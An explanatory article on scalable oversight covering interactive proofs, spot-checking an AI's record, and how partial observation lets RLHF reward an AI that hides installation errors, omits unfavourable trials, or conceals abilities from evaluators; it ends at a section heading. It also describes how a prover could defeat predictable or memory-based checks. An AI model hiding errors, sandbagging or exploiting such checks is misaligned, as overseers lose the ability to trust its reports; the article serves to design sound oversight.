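# When a weaker overseer can reliably check a stronger AI's output

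## Background: what it means to check an AI that knows more

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising an AI on tasks a human judge could not manage unaided, which is roughly how *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines the term. In the basic case, an overseer, either a person or a weaker AI, must decide whether to accept a stronger AI's answer. Redoing the work would defeat the purpose of asking, so the overseer needs a check that takes far less work than the task and still separates right answers from wrong ones, even when training has made the AI good at persuading people.

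Suppose a hospital asks an AI whether the published trials show that a certain drug prevents migraine. The AI searches the literature, discards studies with clear methodological flaws, keeps only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks, and pools the rest with a random-effects model, a statistical method that allows the drug's true effect to differ from trial to trial. The search finds 1,200 studies and the AI has to answer five questions about each, so its final "yes" rests on 6,000 small judgments. A pharmacologist could settle any one of them in ten minutes, but settling them all would take her 1,000 hours, about half a working year. The numbers are illustrative. The procedure follows an example in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), in which a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students.

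### What the overseer lacks

An AI can be ahead of its overseer in evidence, skill or time, and all three gaps can occur in the drug report. The AI ran the search, so it may hold evidence the overseer has never seen. If forty unfavourable trials are missing from its list, she won't find them by checking the other studies, however carefully she does it. She may also have every paper and still lack the skill to tell whether a random-effects model suits trials that differ as much as these do. Or she may lack time (or computing power, if the overseer is a program). She can answer any one of the 6,000 questions, but she can't answer them all in the week she has.

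One way to tell these gaps apart is to ask what would close them. Providing the missing files will not help an overseer who cannot follow the statistics, and another six months of reading will not reveal trials that the AI left out.

The theorems about checking mostly address a shortage of time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that theirs cover computations a person could have verified by reading the whole transcript, and they leave open what to do when no transcript of readable length exists. Such results help with missing skill only if someone can break the expert judgment into steps the overseer can follow, and they help with hidden evidence only if the overseer can get the records without going through the AI. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, include this last condition in their example of a conference organiser who checks an AI's timetable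 for clashes. The organiser lists the requirements before the dialogue begins and compares every reply with the original records, so the AI cannot persuade the organiser to ignore a clash.

### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists gave the shortage of time a precise form in 1985, when Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and separately Babai, introduced the interactive proof. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, sets out the standard definition. Two parties see the same input x. The prover, which may have unlimited computing power and which nobody trusts, announces a value y and claims that y = f(x), where f is some function that is expensive to compute. The verifier, which must run quickly, sends messages that may depend on its own random bits, receives replies, and at the end accepts or rejects. The protocol has to meet two requirements:

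- Completeness: if y = f(x) and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δ_c.
- Soundness: if y ≠ f(x), the verifier accepts with probability at most δ_s, whatever the prover does.

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to get alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete. By convention, both errors must be at most 1/3. The exact threshold hardly matters, because repeating the check shrinks the error. If honest provers always succeed, the verifier can require ten passes out of ten, which reduces a soundness error of 1/3 to about 1 in 59,000.

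The probability in both requirements comes from the verifier's random bits, for one fixed claim. This makes soundness a much stronger property than a good track record. A judge who is right on 95% of test cases may be wrong every single time on the remaining kind, and an AI that training rewards for acceptance has every opportunity to find that kind. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to using one language model to check another: such judges agree well with people on average, yet they favour answers by position, by length or because they wrote them. Soundness has to hold for each false claim and each strategy of the prover. (Some protocols achieve it only against provers with limited computing power. Thaler calls these arguments, to keep them apart from proofs.)

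Randomness also makes the conversation useful. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out both sides in advance, and the verifier would gain nothing by asking the questions instead of reading the transcript.

### Freivalds' check

A check that Freivalds published in 1977 shows both properties on a problem small enough to do by hand. The prover claims that the product of two matrices A and B is C. The verifier tosses a coin for each column of C, writes the results as a vector t of zeros and ones, and tests whether A(Bt) = Ct. This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, which require little computation, and the verifier never computes AB.

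If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), their product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). Suppose the prover sends a C with rows (4, 4) and (10, 9), which has one wrong entry. If the coins give t = (1, 1), then Bt = (2, 3) and A(Bt) = (8, 18), but Ct = (8, 19), so the verifier rejects C. If the coins give t = (1, 0), then A(Bt) and Ct both equal (4, 10), and the verifier accepts the wrong C. Two of the four possible vectors expose the error.

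For matrices of any size, the check catches a wrong C with probability at least one half. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. With every coin fixed except the one for column k, the j-th entry of Dt takes two different values depending on how that last coin lands, and at most one of them can be zero. The soundness error is therefore at most 1/2. A correct C always passes, so the completeness error is 0. Five independent runs reduce the bound on the soundness error to 1/32, and twenty reduce it to less than one in a million.

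Zhang and colleagues count the operations for 20 × 20 matrices. Five runs of the check take 11,700 additions and multiplications, only a quarter fewer than the 15,600 needed to multiply the matrices directly. The saving grows with size, because multiplying two n × n matrices directly takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of n, while the number for the check grows with the square. At 1,000 × 1,000, five runs need about 30 million operations, compared with about 2 billion for direct multiplication. Even at 20 × 20, the check is much more likely to find a single wrong entry than recomputing entries at random. With the 2,340 operations of one run, the verifier could recompute 60 of the 400 entries, which would find the error 15% of the time, while the run would find it at least 50% of the time.

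Thaler presents a version that replaces the coins with powers of one random number r, so that t = (1, r, r², …), working modulo a prime p. Multiplying a row of C by t then gives a polynomial in r of degree at most n − 1. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than n − 1 points, so the soundness error of one run drops to (n − 1)/p. With n = 20 and a prime near one million, that is about 2 in 100,000.

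The guarantee holds only if the verifier has the true A and B and does its own arithmetic correctly, and if the prover commits to C before the verifier draws t. A prover that knew t would be (1, 0) could put any error in the second column without being caught. A soundness error of 1/32 limits how often a wrong product is accepted. It does not mean that an accepted product is correct with probability 31/32, because that probability also depends on how many of the submitted products are wrong. If 950 of 1,000 submitted products are wrong, up to 30 of those may pass five runs alongside the 50 correct ones, and more than a third of the accepted products would then be wrong.

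### Human judgment as an oracle

Later theorems extended this kind of checking to much harder problems. The best known, IP = PSPACE, shows that a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, even if solving it would take exponentially long. Why, then, can't the hospital use one of these protocols to check the drug report?

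These interactive proofs are hard to use when a computation depends on human judgment. The prover and verifier rewrite the computation as a polynomial, so "x and y" becomes xy, "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), and variables that stood for 0 or 1 now range over a large set of numbers. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so a test at one random point exposes nearly any false claim, much as in Thaler's version of Freivalds' check. The verifier then has to evaluate the polynomial at that point, even if one step of the computation is to ask a pharmacologist whether trial 312 has a clear flaw. She can judge trial 312, but at the random point the bits of the trial's number become values such as 58, 7 and 91, which don't identify any trial.

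Theorists therefore model human judgment as an oracle, a function that takes a question as a string of bits and returns an answer in one step. Nobody can inspect how the function works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use oracles to model search results and sensor readings, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses one to model the web. Theorists can then measure human effort as the number of times the verifier consults the oracle. For the drug report, that number is 6,000 if the overseer checks everything, and a useful protocol would reduce it to a few dozen.

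In this model, human judgments also define the right answer by assumption. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is true of analyses of this type. If pharmacologists share a blind spot about some source of bias, a protocol can be sound in the technical sense and still endorse a report with the same blind spot.

A protocol relativises if its guarantee holds no matter which oracle is added. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because the equality fails with a randomly chosen oracle. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, give another reason to want this property: nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have, so a guarantee should depend as little as possible on a system's internals. In 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute made it a rule that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to matter for AI safety,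 and both Guan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues quote this rule. The rule limits what can be checked, because no single-prover protocol can efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle. Much of the research on oversight works around this limit by restricting the computation or adding a second prover.

The institute's team calls the rule a heuristic, partly because it had no exact definition of a non-relativising result. Someone may yet find an application that breaks the rule, which the team would welcome, since techniques that fail to relativise are often more powerful. The team also meant the rule for messy verifiers such as people, and other techniques become available where a precise checker exists. In the drug report, for example, a program can recheck the pooling, which is ordinary arithmetic once the list of trials and their results is settled. The rule applies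 to the earlier step of selecting the trials.

The team regards relativising as necessary but not sufficient, because giving the prover and verifier the same oracle captures the limits of human intuition but not of the machine's. An honest AI may not have enough computing time to find the flaw in a long argument, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

### Arrangements for oversight, in use and in training

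In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer and replies to the judge's questions. In debate, two AIs argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. In recursive oversight, the overseer checks a hard task with the help of AI assistants whose work on easier tasks has already passed a check. The hospital has one report and one AI to question about it, so it is in a consultancy even if it didn't choose to be. Zhang and colleagues note that people who use an AI are usually in this position.

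The hospital wants to accept or reject one report. Much of the research instead uses the overseer's verdict as a training signal, a label or score that changes how the AI behaves on later tasks. The human time required then multiplies with the number of labels. Guan and colleagues describe an AI in training that must use hundreds of pages of records to decide which laws a company has broken. An expert who reads every page produces just one label. If a developer wanted 10,000 labelled drug reports and had people make every judgment in each, the work would take 10 million hours. At 20 judgments per report, it would take about 33,000 hours.

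The two uses also tolerate different errors. The hospital needs the chance of a false acceptance to be small on the particular report it is checking. In training, a check that passes every true report and one false report in three still rewards true reports at three times the rate of false ones, and over many rounds that may be enough to teach the AI to report truthfully. An error that recurs on every report of a certain kind does far more damage in training, because the AI can learn to produce reports of that kind.

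In the debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the human's role differs between training and use. During training, the competing AIs predict what a person would say about each step, and human raters answer only the verifier's questions, so the amount of human labour equals the number of questions the verifier asks. Once the system is in use, no person takes part. The user trusts the first AI's output as long as the second raises no objection, so the user would learn of an error in the drug report only if training had taught the second AI to spot errors of that sort and object to them.

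## Finding out what the overseer cannot see

Before choosing between consultancy, debate and recursive oversight, an assessor should find out whether the overseer could judge the output without help. This is easy to get wrong, because an overseer who lacks evidence can still feel sure of her verdict. In an OpenAI experiment from 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated how well it grasped a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it appeared to be holding the ball, and the raters approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite this as an early case of feedback that went wrong because of what the evaluators believed. A second camera would have helped these raters much more than extra skill or time.

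### Ratings based on part of the picture

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation mathematically. An AI's actions produce a sequence of states s, such as everything that happens on a computer during a software installation. The sequence's true value to the human is its return, G(s). She sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence that could have produced it. When she compares two logs, she averages G over her belief for each and tends to prefer the log with the higher average. The larger the difference, the more reliably she prefers it.

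Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training on such comparisons, treats her choices as if she had seen everything. If each sequence always produces the same log, then with unlimited data RLHF learns the apparent return G_obs(s), which is the return she expects after reading the log of s. It then favours the policy (rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected apparent return, J_obs, but the developer wanted the one with the highest expected true return, J.

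For a single sequence, the overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each is zero when the difference runs the other way. Lang and colleagues average these errors over the sequences a policy produces, and use the averages to define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average E⁺ than the reference and a higher J_obs. The human overrates it more, and it looks better to her.
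- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average E⁻ than the reference and a lower J. The human underrates it less, but the AI has given up real value to achieve that.

Overjustification is a failure even though it corrects a mistaken impression. The paper gives the example of a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting on last week's work, when fifteen minutes would have covered it and left the rest for planning.

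Training produces at least one of these failures whenever the apparent and true objectives have different optimal policies. Suppose each sequence produces one fixed log. Let π_obs be a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J, and let π* be one that is best by J but not by J_obs. Then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*. The proof requires no assumption about what the AI intends. For every policy, J_obs − J equals the average E⁺ minus the average E⁻. Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so it raises this difference. Either the average E⁺ rises, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or the average E⁻ falls, which together with the lower J is overjustification.

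### An installation with a hidden error

In one of the paper's examples, an AI installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 to the user, and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. Success with CUDA adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The AI can also run the installation with a command that discards error messages. The user dislikes hidden failures, so a failure under that command subtracts 6 instead of 5. A log that reports only the drivers could mean that the AI stopped there, or that CUDA failed and the AI hid it. Let h be the probability the user assigns to a hidden failure when she reads such a log.

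Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time and h is 0.5.

| After installing the drivers, the AI | True value J | Apparent value J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Normal logging is best for the user, but RLHF selects hiding, which is a case of deceptive inflation. When a hidden installation fails, the outcome is worth 1 − 6 = −5, but the user thinks the AI may have stopped and values the log at −2. She overrates the outcome by 3 in half of all runs, so the average overestimate, E⁺, is 1.5.

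A more suspicious user would avoid this result. An openly reported failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4 to her, and the ambiguous log is worth 1 − 6h, so hiding a failure looks worse to her than reporting it once h is above 5/6. But too much suspicion can lead to overjustification. If the installation succeeds only one time in ten, the AI does best to stop after the drivers, which has a true value of 1. With h at 0.9, however, the user assigns a value of −4.4 to the log of an AI that stopped. Installing with normal logging has an apparent value of −2.5, so RLHF selects that, and the AI attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding a failed one.

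If the chance of success is above zero and below one third, no value of h makes RLHF train the AI to stop. A hidden attempt that fails leaves the same log as stopping, and one that succeeds leaves a much better log, so hiding always looks better than stopping. Telling the raters to be more careful or more trusting only changes which mistake the AI learns.

Lang and colleagues also ran these examples with a simulated human, and in the CUDA case the trained AI switched from hiding errors to logging them honestly at the point the formula predicted. This confirms the algebra in an environment with seven states, but it isn't evidence about how real raters read real logs. In the drug report, an AI that drops the forty unfavourable trials without saying so is likewise doing what the error-hiding command does, and an AI that attaches a page of explanation for each rejected study may be overjustifying.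 When an AI gains approval in training without being right more often, experimenters call it judge hacking.

### When the developer knows what the human saw

RLHF goes wrong here partly because it interprets the human's ratings incorrectly. Could the developer infer what she really wants from those ratings by knowing what she saw and what she believed?

Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, the ratings determine the return function G up to an additive constant and what they call the ambiguity. The constant never affects which policy is best. The ambiguity contains every change to G that comes from changing the values of individual states and that averages to zero under the human's belief for every log she could see. (In symbols, it is ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ turns the values of states into returns.) If the ambiguity contains only the zero change, the ratings determine the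 true objective up to a constant.

Another installation example shows how this can work even when the human cannot tell two outcomes apart. An AI installs Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical library whose installer reports only errors. If the log mentions only Python, either NumPy installed silently or the AI never tried to install it. Doing nothing is worth 0. The human's other ratings show that a failed NumPy attempt on its own is worth −1 and that Python followed by a failed attempt is worth 0, so Python must be worth 1. Suppose she values the ambiguous log at 5.5, and the developer knows she thinks there is a 90% chance that NumPy installed silently. If V is the value of installing Python and then NumPy silently, then 5.5 = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × V, so V = 6.

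The CUDA example has no such solution. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI switched off error messages, and neither outcome can produce any other log. The human values that log at 11. If she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, her ratings fit a value of 11 for each, and equally well a value of −89 for success under normal logging and 111 for success with error messages switched off. An AI trained on the second pair of values would switch off error messages every time, even though the developer had modelled the human perfectly. Showing her the actual commands in some of these runs would let the developer find out which values she holds.

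In four test settings where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, training with the correct belief model found the right policy in three. It failed in a CUDA setting, and the authors attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicts leftover ambiguity there too. They also prove that without ambiguity, a small error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred objective. The bound is weaker when the ratings barely distinguish two objectives.

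All this concerns learning what the human values, which doesn't help her check a particular output. A developer who has worked out that silent success is worth 6 still can't tell from the log whether NumPy is installed, and a hospital that has stated its priorities perfectly still can't see the forty missing trials.

### Modelling beliefs about features

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't hold probabilities over everything that might have happened on a computer, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features. The human judges an output by how strongly she believes each feature is present, and each feature has a fixed weight in her values.

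In one of the paper's examples, the overseer rates blocks of code on four features: a security vulnerability, a syntax error, simplicity and validity. Suppose, for illustration, that she gives these features weights of −10, −4, 1 and 5. One block is valid but contains a vulnerability that she misses, so she rates it 5, though its true value to her is −5. If she never notices a vulnerability in any block, her ratings don't depend on the first weight. They are as consistent with a weight of +10 as with −10, and an AI trained on the wrong guess would put vulnerabilities into its code. Suppose she also rates a second valid block −5 because she notices a vulnerability in it. Validity contributes 5, so the vulnerability must contribute −10. The ratings now determine that weight, even though she still misses the vulnerability in the first block.

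In general, the ratings determine the objective if the true feature profile of every possible output is a weighted sum of the profiles the rater believed she saw. When they don't determine it, prior knowledge of her values can sometimes supply what is missing. But the developer has to know that she missed the vulnerability in order to attribute her rating of 5 to "valid code" rather than "valid code with a vulnerability". Oversight is hard in the first place because too few people know what the rater failed to notice.

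Lang and Forré partly solve this problem by showing that the belief model need not be exact. A richer model is enough if it can reproduce every pairing of objective and ratings that the true model allows, and if the ratings leave no ambiguity within it. But a richer model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so removing that ambiguity may take more varied ratings. They propose building such models from the internal features of large AI systems, but leave the testing to others.

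### Cases the evaluator cannot tell apart

The log files in these examples sort events into groups, and the reader cannot tell apart events in the same group. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) bases a general theory of evaluation on such groups. Every agent, human or AI, has a perception map that turns each case into a percept. Cases with the same percept form a cell, and the cells make up the agent's partition. The theory's one axiom is that an agent's behaviour depends on a case only through the agent's percept of it. An evaluator must therefore give the same verdict on any two cases in the same cell. If a complete drug report and a report with forty trials removed look the same to the pharmacologist, she will accept both or reject both.

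Such an evaluator can learn about another system's partition with Mahran's "echo test", in which she sends the system a case and accepts any reply that she cannot distinguish from that case. If each cell of her own partition contains at least one possible reply, no other test that she can grade reveals more about which distinctions the system draws.

In Mahran's worked example, each case is a solution with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty cases. The evaluator is a judge whose rubric covers only the final answer, so the cases fall into ten cells, each containing a valid and a flawed solution with the same answer. Mahran tests four systems.

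| System | Reads the reasoning | Reads the final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | yes | correctly | can pass |
| X | no | correctly | can pass |
| Y | no | mistakes 8 for 3 | fails |
| Z | yes | mistakes 8 for 3 | fails |

X answers every case with "valid" and the right number. W can do the same, and then the judge cannot tell them apart. A pass therefore shows that the system distinguishes all ten final answers, but it never shows that the system sees nothing more, because a system that sees more can always act as if it saw less. Y and Z must each give the same reply to "valid, 3" and "valid, 8". The judge requires different replies, so each fails on at least one of those cases.

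This matters most when an assessor wants to show that an AI cannot do something dangerous. If W is hiding its ability to read the reasoning, a detector that treats failure as a sign of concealment will flag Y and Z, which are hiding nothing, and clear W. Mahran concludes that a safety case built on behaviour alone must assume that the AI cooperates with the test. Changing the system can sometimes reveal more than questioning it. Tice and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Mahran discusses, added random noise to the weights of models instructed to underperform, and the models' scores rose significantly in all 17 pairings of model and benchmark. The noise makes the model a slightly different system, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem.

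### When a second evaluator helps

A new evaluator adds information exactly when it distinguishes two cases that none of the existing evaluators can tell apart. Another judge that reads only the final answer leaves the ten cells unchanged. A judge that reads only the reasoning sorts the cases into just two cells, but together with the judge that reads only the answer, it separates all twenty cases.

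Adding the second judge lets W prove that it reads the reasoning. But if W keeps answering "valid" to everything, it fails on the flawed solutions, just as X does, and the judges still can't tell whether it is hiding an ability or lacks it.

The number of evaluators therefore matters less than how they differ. Asking one judge repeatedly can average out random errors, which this theory doesn't model, but it can't reveal a distinction that the judge never draws. Goel and colleagues (2025), whom Mahran cites, found that frontier models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. To the extent that similar mistakes come from similar blind spots, a panel of such models is less diverse than it appears.

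A similar result covers sources of evidence that the AI can influence. If the AI fully controls one source, but the overseer compares it with others that the AI cannot influence, the AI can hide only differences that none of those other sources show. Suppose the AI's drug report lists 1,200 studies. If the database's own record of the search lists 1,240, the overseer can see that 40 are missing. But if the record shows only that a search took place, it won't reveal whether the AI left out 40 studies. Asking the AI to explain its search adds no independent evidence, because the AI controls the explanation too.

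### Does behaviour depend only on what an agent perceives?

Real systems break Mahran's axiom in at least two ways. They may answer at random, and they may remember earlier questions.

The judge can limit the effect of random guessing by repeating its questions. Suppose Y, which cannot tell 3 from 8, picks one of them by coin toss each time. It passes both cases with probability 1/4, the most any such strategy can achieve. If the judge asks about each case ten times, the chance that Y passes every time is below one in a million.

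Memory can do more harm. Suppose Y keeps track of its replies and alternates between 3 and 8. If the judge always asks about the 3 first, Y passes no matter how often the test is repeated. The judge can prevent this by putting each question to a fresh copy of the system. An assessor can check for this effect of memory by sending identical cases with identical settings, first in separate sessions and then in one long session, and comparing the replies.

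Human overseers don't satisfy the axiom strictly either. A tired pharmacologist may reject a report on Friday that she would have accepted on Monday. But a weaker version still holds. If she cannot tell two reports apart, they have the same chance of approval when she is in the same condition, so her verdict cannot depend on the difference between them.

Treating whatever influenced the reply as part of the case always makes the axiom hold, and Mahran does this with random seeds. The theorems then hold, but the assessor has to keep the seed fixed or deal with a much larger set of cases. Mahran also counts copying as a form of perception, so a system that can repeat its prompt word for word separates every prompt from every other and passes the echo test, whether or not it understands any of them. Since language models can generally copy text, passing this test shows very little about their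 skill, and a test of competence has to ask for something they can't produce by copying.

In practice, the evaluator can be certain of the floor only if it probes every case, which is easy with twenty solutions but infeasible with all possible drug reports. Mahran leaves open how many probes it takes to find a pair that a system confuses. To hide an ability, a system also has to know how its evaluator perceives. The theorem establishes that a sharper system could pass for a duller one, but experiments are needed to find out how often AI systems manage it.

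### When the human also knows something the AI does not

The pharmacologist has information of her own. She may know that most of her migraine patients are over seventy. If the AI doesn't know this, it can't tell whether she would care that the trials excluded people of that age. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies cases like this, in which only the human knows her values and only the AI knows the quality of what it proposes.

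In the paper's example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed. The floor operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. She values the fast retrieval at 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. Her expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead. She would step in only if she put the chance of a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

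The robot can ask for a review, which lowers the payoff by 100. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the operator would want to stop a hazardous retrieval. If she treats a request as routine, she will approve anyway, so asking only loses 100. The robot therefore goes ahead without asking and the load falls, although the robot knew of the danger and she would have wanted to stop it. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, a request raises her estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30% to certainty, and she calls off the retrieval if she would want to stop a hazardous one. Compared with never asking, this rule gains 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal on average. It is worthwhile whenever the chance that she would want to intervene is above 100/840, or about 12%, however safe she thought the shelf was.

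The operator could also learn from experience. Under Tong's numbers, nine in ten hazardous retrievals end with a dropped item or a toppled stack, which never happens with a sound shelf, so she would know after one accident that the hazard is real. If the robot clearly requests review, she can learn this without an accident. But in the model, the robot and operator want the same outcome. An AI rewarded in training for gaining approval may have no reason to point out a problem, so an overseer can take a warning seriously without treating silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.

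### Questions to answer before choosing a protocol

An assessor can settle most of the following with a small trial, before any theorem about protocols comes into play.

- Can anyone produce two outputs that deserve opposite verdicts but look the same to the overseer? For the drug report, take a complete list of trials, delete forty unfavourable ones from a copy, and ask several pharmacologists which version is complete. If they do no better than chance, the hospital needs another source of evidence before it needs a protocol.
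- If they can tell the versions apart, how long does it take, and what help do they need? The answers show whether the overseer is short of time or of skill.
- What does the overseer assume when something is missing? Raters can write down what they think happened as well as giving a score. Comparing their notes with full records of a few cases shows whether an AI would gain by leaving things out, or by explaining too much.
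- Which of her sources can the AI influence? Trials that the pharmacologist already knows from her own files are useful here, because she can look for them in the AI's list without warning it.
- Does the decision depend on the AI being able to do something or being unable to do it? Good behaviour on tests can support the first. For the second, the assessor also needs a reason to believe that the AI was trying, or access to something other than its behaviour.
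- What would the AI have to know about the overseer's aims to recognise a problem that matters to her, and what happens when it reports one? If she approves nine out of ten such reports without reading them, a tenfold improvement in the AI's warnings will change very little.

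## Checking one AI's answer by sampling its claims

When an overseer has the evidence and skill to check an AI's work but not enough time, the obvious thing to try is a spot check. The pharmacologist picks some of the AI's judgments at random, redoes them herself, and accepts the report if her answers match the AI's. How far she can rely on this depends on how many judgments would have to be wrong to make the report's conclusion wrong.

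### Why one wrong answer can decide the result

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that no single-prover protocol can efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle. (ROM stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are like coin tosses.) The proof centers on a computation that sends the oracle many yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd or even, so changing any one answer changes the result.

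Suppose the computation asks 10,000 questions and the verifier can afford 100. A cheating prover picks one of the 10,000 at random, pretends that the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise does exactly what an honest prover would do if that were so. The verifier has at most a 1% chance of asking about the altered answer. If it misses, it sees just what it would have seen with an oracle that really gave that answer, and with that oracle the prover's claim would be true. A verifier that always accepts true claims will therefore accept this false one at least 99% of the time. (The formula in the paper is less tight and gives 81% for these numbers.)

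Asking the prover more questions doesn't help, because it can answer all of them consistently. Assuming that the prover has limited computing power doesn't help either, because cheating takes little more work than answering honestly. Barbara and colleagues also prove a companion result about provers that claim to have found something, such as a string of t bits that passes t of the oracle's tests. In this setting the verifier may consult the oracle far more than t times, but no protocol works for all such claims if the prover's messages are much shorter than the string.

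Overseers rarely need to know whether a number is odd, but some more ordinary tasks also have results that one wrong answer can change. Chen and colleagues open their paper with an AI that drafts a legal contract, where producing one training label means verifying that every passage is correct. If 999 passages are sound and one removes the client's right to sue, the contract is bad, and an AI can reverse that verdict by misreporting only that passage. Rechecking the AI's logic won't reveal the misreport. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) explains that one incorrect answer can change the outcome even though every ordinary step of the computation is valid.

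### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the theorem by restricting the computations. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A majority vote with 7,000 yes answers out of 10,000 keeps the same result if any 1,999 answers change, so it is robust at just under 20%. With 5,100 yes answers, the result is safe against only 99 changes, or under 1%.

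Their definition requires robustness on every input, so a majority vote fails it because some votes are close. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the input being checked, which is enough for a hospital with one report to check. Goldwasser and Kalai require even less. They allow a true claim to be fragile, as long as it would take many wrong answers to support a false one.

This one-sided version suggests a way to build in a margin. If the hospital needs to know whether more than half of 10,000 judgments favour the drug, it can ask the AI to prove that at least 55% do. If the true share is half or less, any record that shows 55% contains at least 500 wrong answers, even if the real vote was close. However, an honest AI can no longer get a result between 50% and 55% accepted.

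When later questions depend on earlier answers, Chen and colleagues work out the later questions afresh after each changed answer, and count an answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the question then asked. Suppose the pharmacologist first decides whether the report should measure the number of migraines or their severity, and the other 9,999 questions follow from that choice. If the AI misreports her choice and answers everything after it truthfully, it has given one wrong answer, although nearly every row of its record differs from the correct one. A computation in which one early decision settles the result is therefore not robust at any useful level, even if every later step is a majority vote.

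### Checking a written record

For a robust computation of moderate size, the check is simple and needs no cryptography:

1. The AI hands over a full record of the computation, with every question and the answer it says the pharmacologist would give.
2. A program reruns the procedure from the record. It confirms that the procedure, given those answers, asks exactly those questions and ends with the result the AI claims.
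3. The pharmacologist draws rows at random and answers the questions herself. She accepts the result if all her answers match.

As in Freivalds' check, the AI has to commit to its answers before the rows are drawn, or it would answer only the drawn rows truthfully. Without the rerun, it could fill the record with easy questions and answer them correctly, or ask about the same favourable trial a thousand times. The draw also has to be unpredictable, since an AI that knows the overseer always checks the first 90 rows can put its false answers in the others. Goldwasser and Kalai prove a general version of this last point for proofs sent in a single message. Even for a majority vote, a cheating prover can defeat any verifier that follows a fixed public rule and consults the oracle only a few times, unless the public setup is nearly as long as the input.

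If the result is false, robustness guarantees that more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong. The chance that q random checks miss all of them is at most (1 − ε)^q.

Suppose a wider search finds 2,000 studies, so the AI's report rests on 10,000 judgments, and the conclusion is 5%-robust. The conclusion can then be false only if at least 501 judgments are wrong, and 90 random checks would miss all of them with probability at most 0.95^90, or 0.99%. At ten minutes each, those checks take 15 hours, while checking every judgment would take almost 1,700. But if one wrong judgment can flip the result, the pharmacologist has to check 9,900 judgments for a 99% chance of finding it.

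| Wrong judgments needed for a false result | Checks for a 99% chance of finding one | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 21 | 3.5 |
| 500 (5%) | 90 | 15 |
| 100 (1%) | about 450 | 75 |
| 10 (0.1%) | about 3,700 | 615 |
| 1 (0.01%) | 9,900 | 1,650 |

For a given ε, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the record. With a million judgments and 5% robustness, 90 checks are still enough. Overestimating ε, however, makes the check much less reliable. If the pharmacologist plans for 5% and the true figure is 1%, her 90 checks can miss a false result about 40% of the time. A successful check also supports the conclusion much better than it supports the individual rows, because a record with 100 wrong rows still passes 40% of the time. Those errors don't change a 5%-robust conclusion, but they could mislead a colleague who later uses the record to look up whether trial 312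 had a flaw.

The calculation also assumes that an honest AI gets every row right. In the theorems, the prover can consult the oracle itself, but a real AI usually has to predict what the pharmacologist would say. If it predicts wrongly in 2% of rows, its honest record has only a 16% chance of passing 90 checks with no mismatches. She could tolerate a few mismatches, but then she needs a larger sample. If she checks 1,000 rows and allows up to 33 mismatches, she has less than a 1% chance of rejecting a record with 2% of its rows wrong, and less than a 1% chance of accepting one with 5% wrong.

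### When the record is too long to rerun

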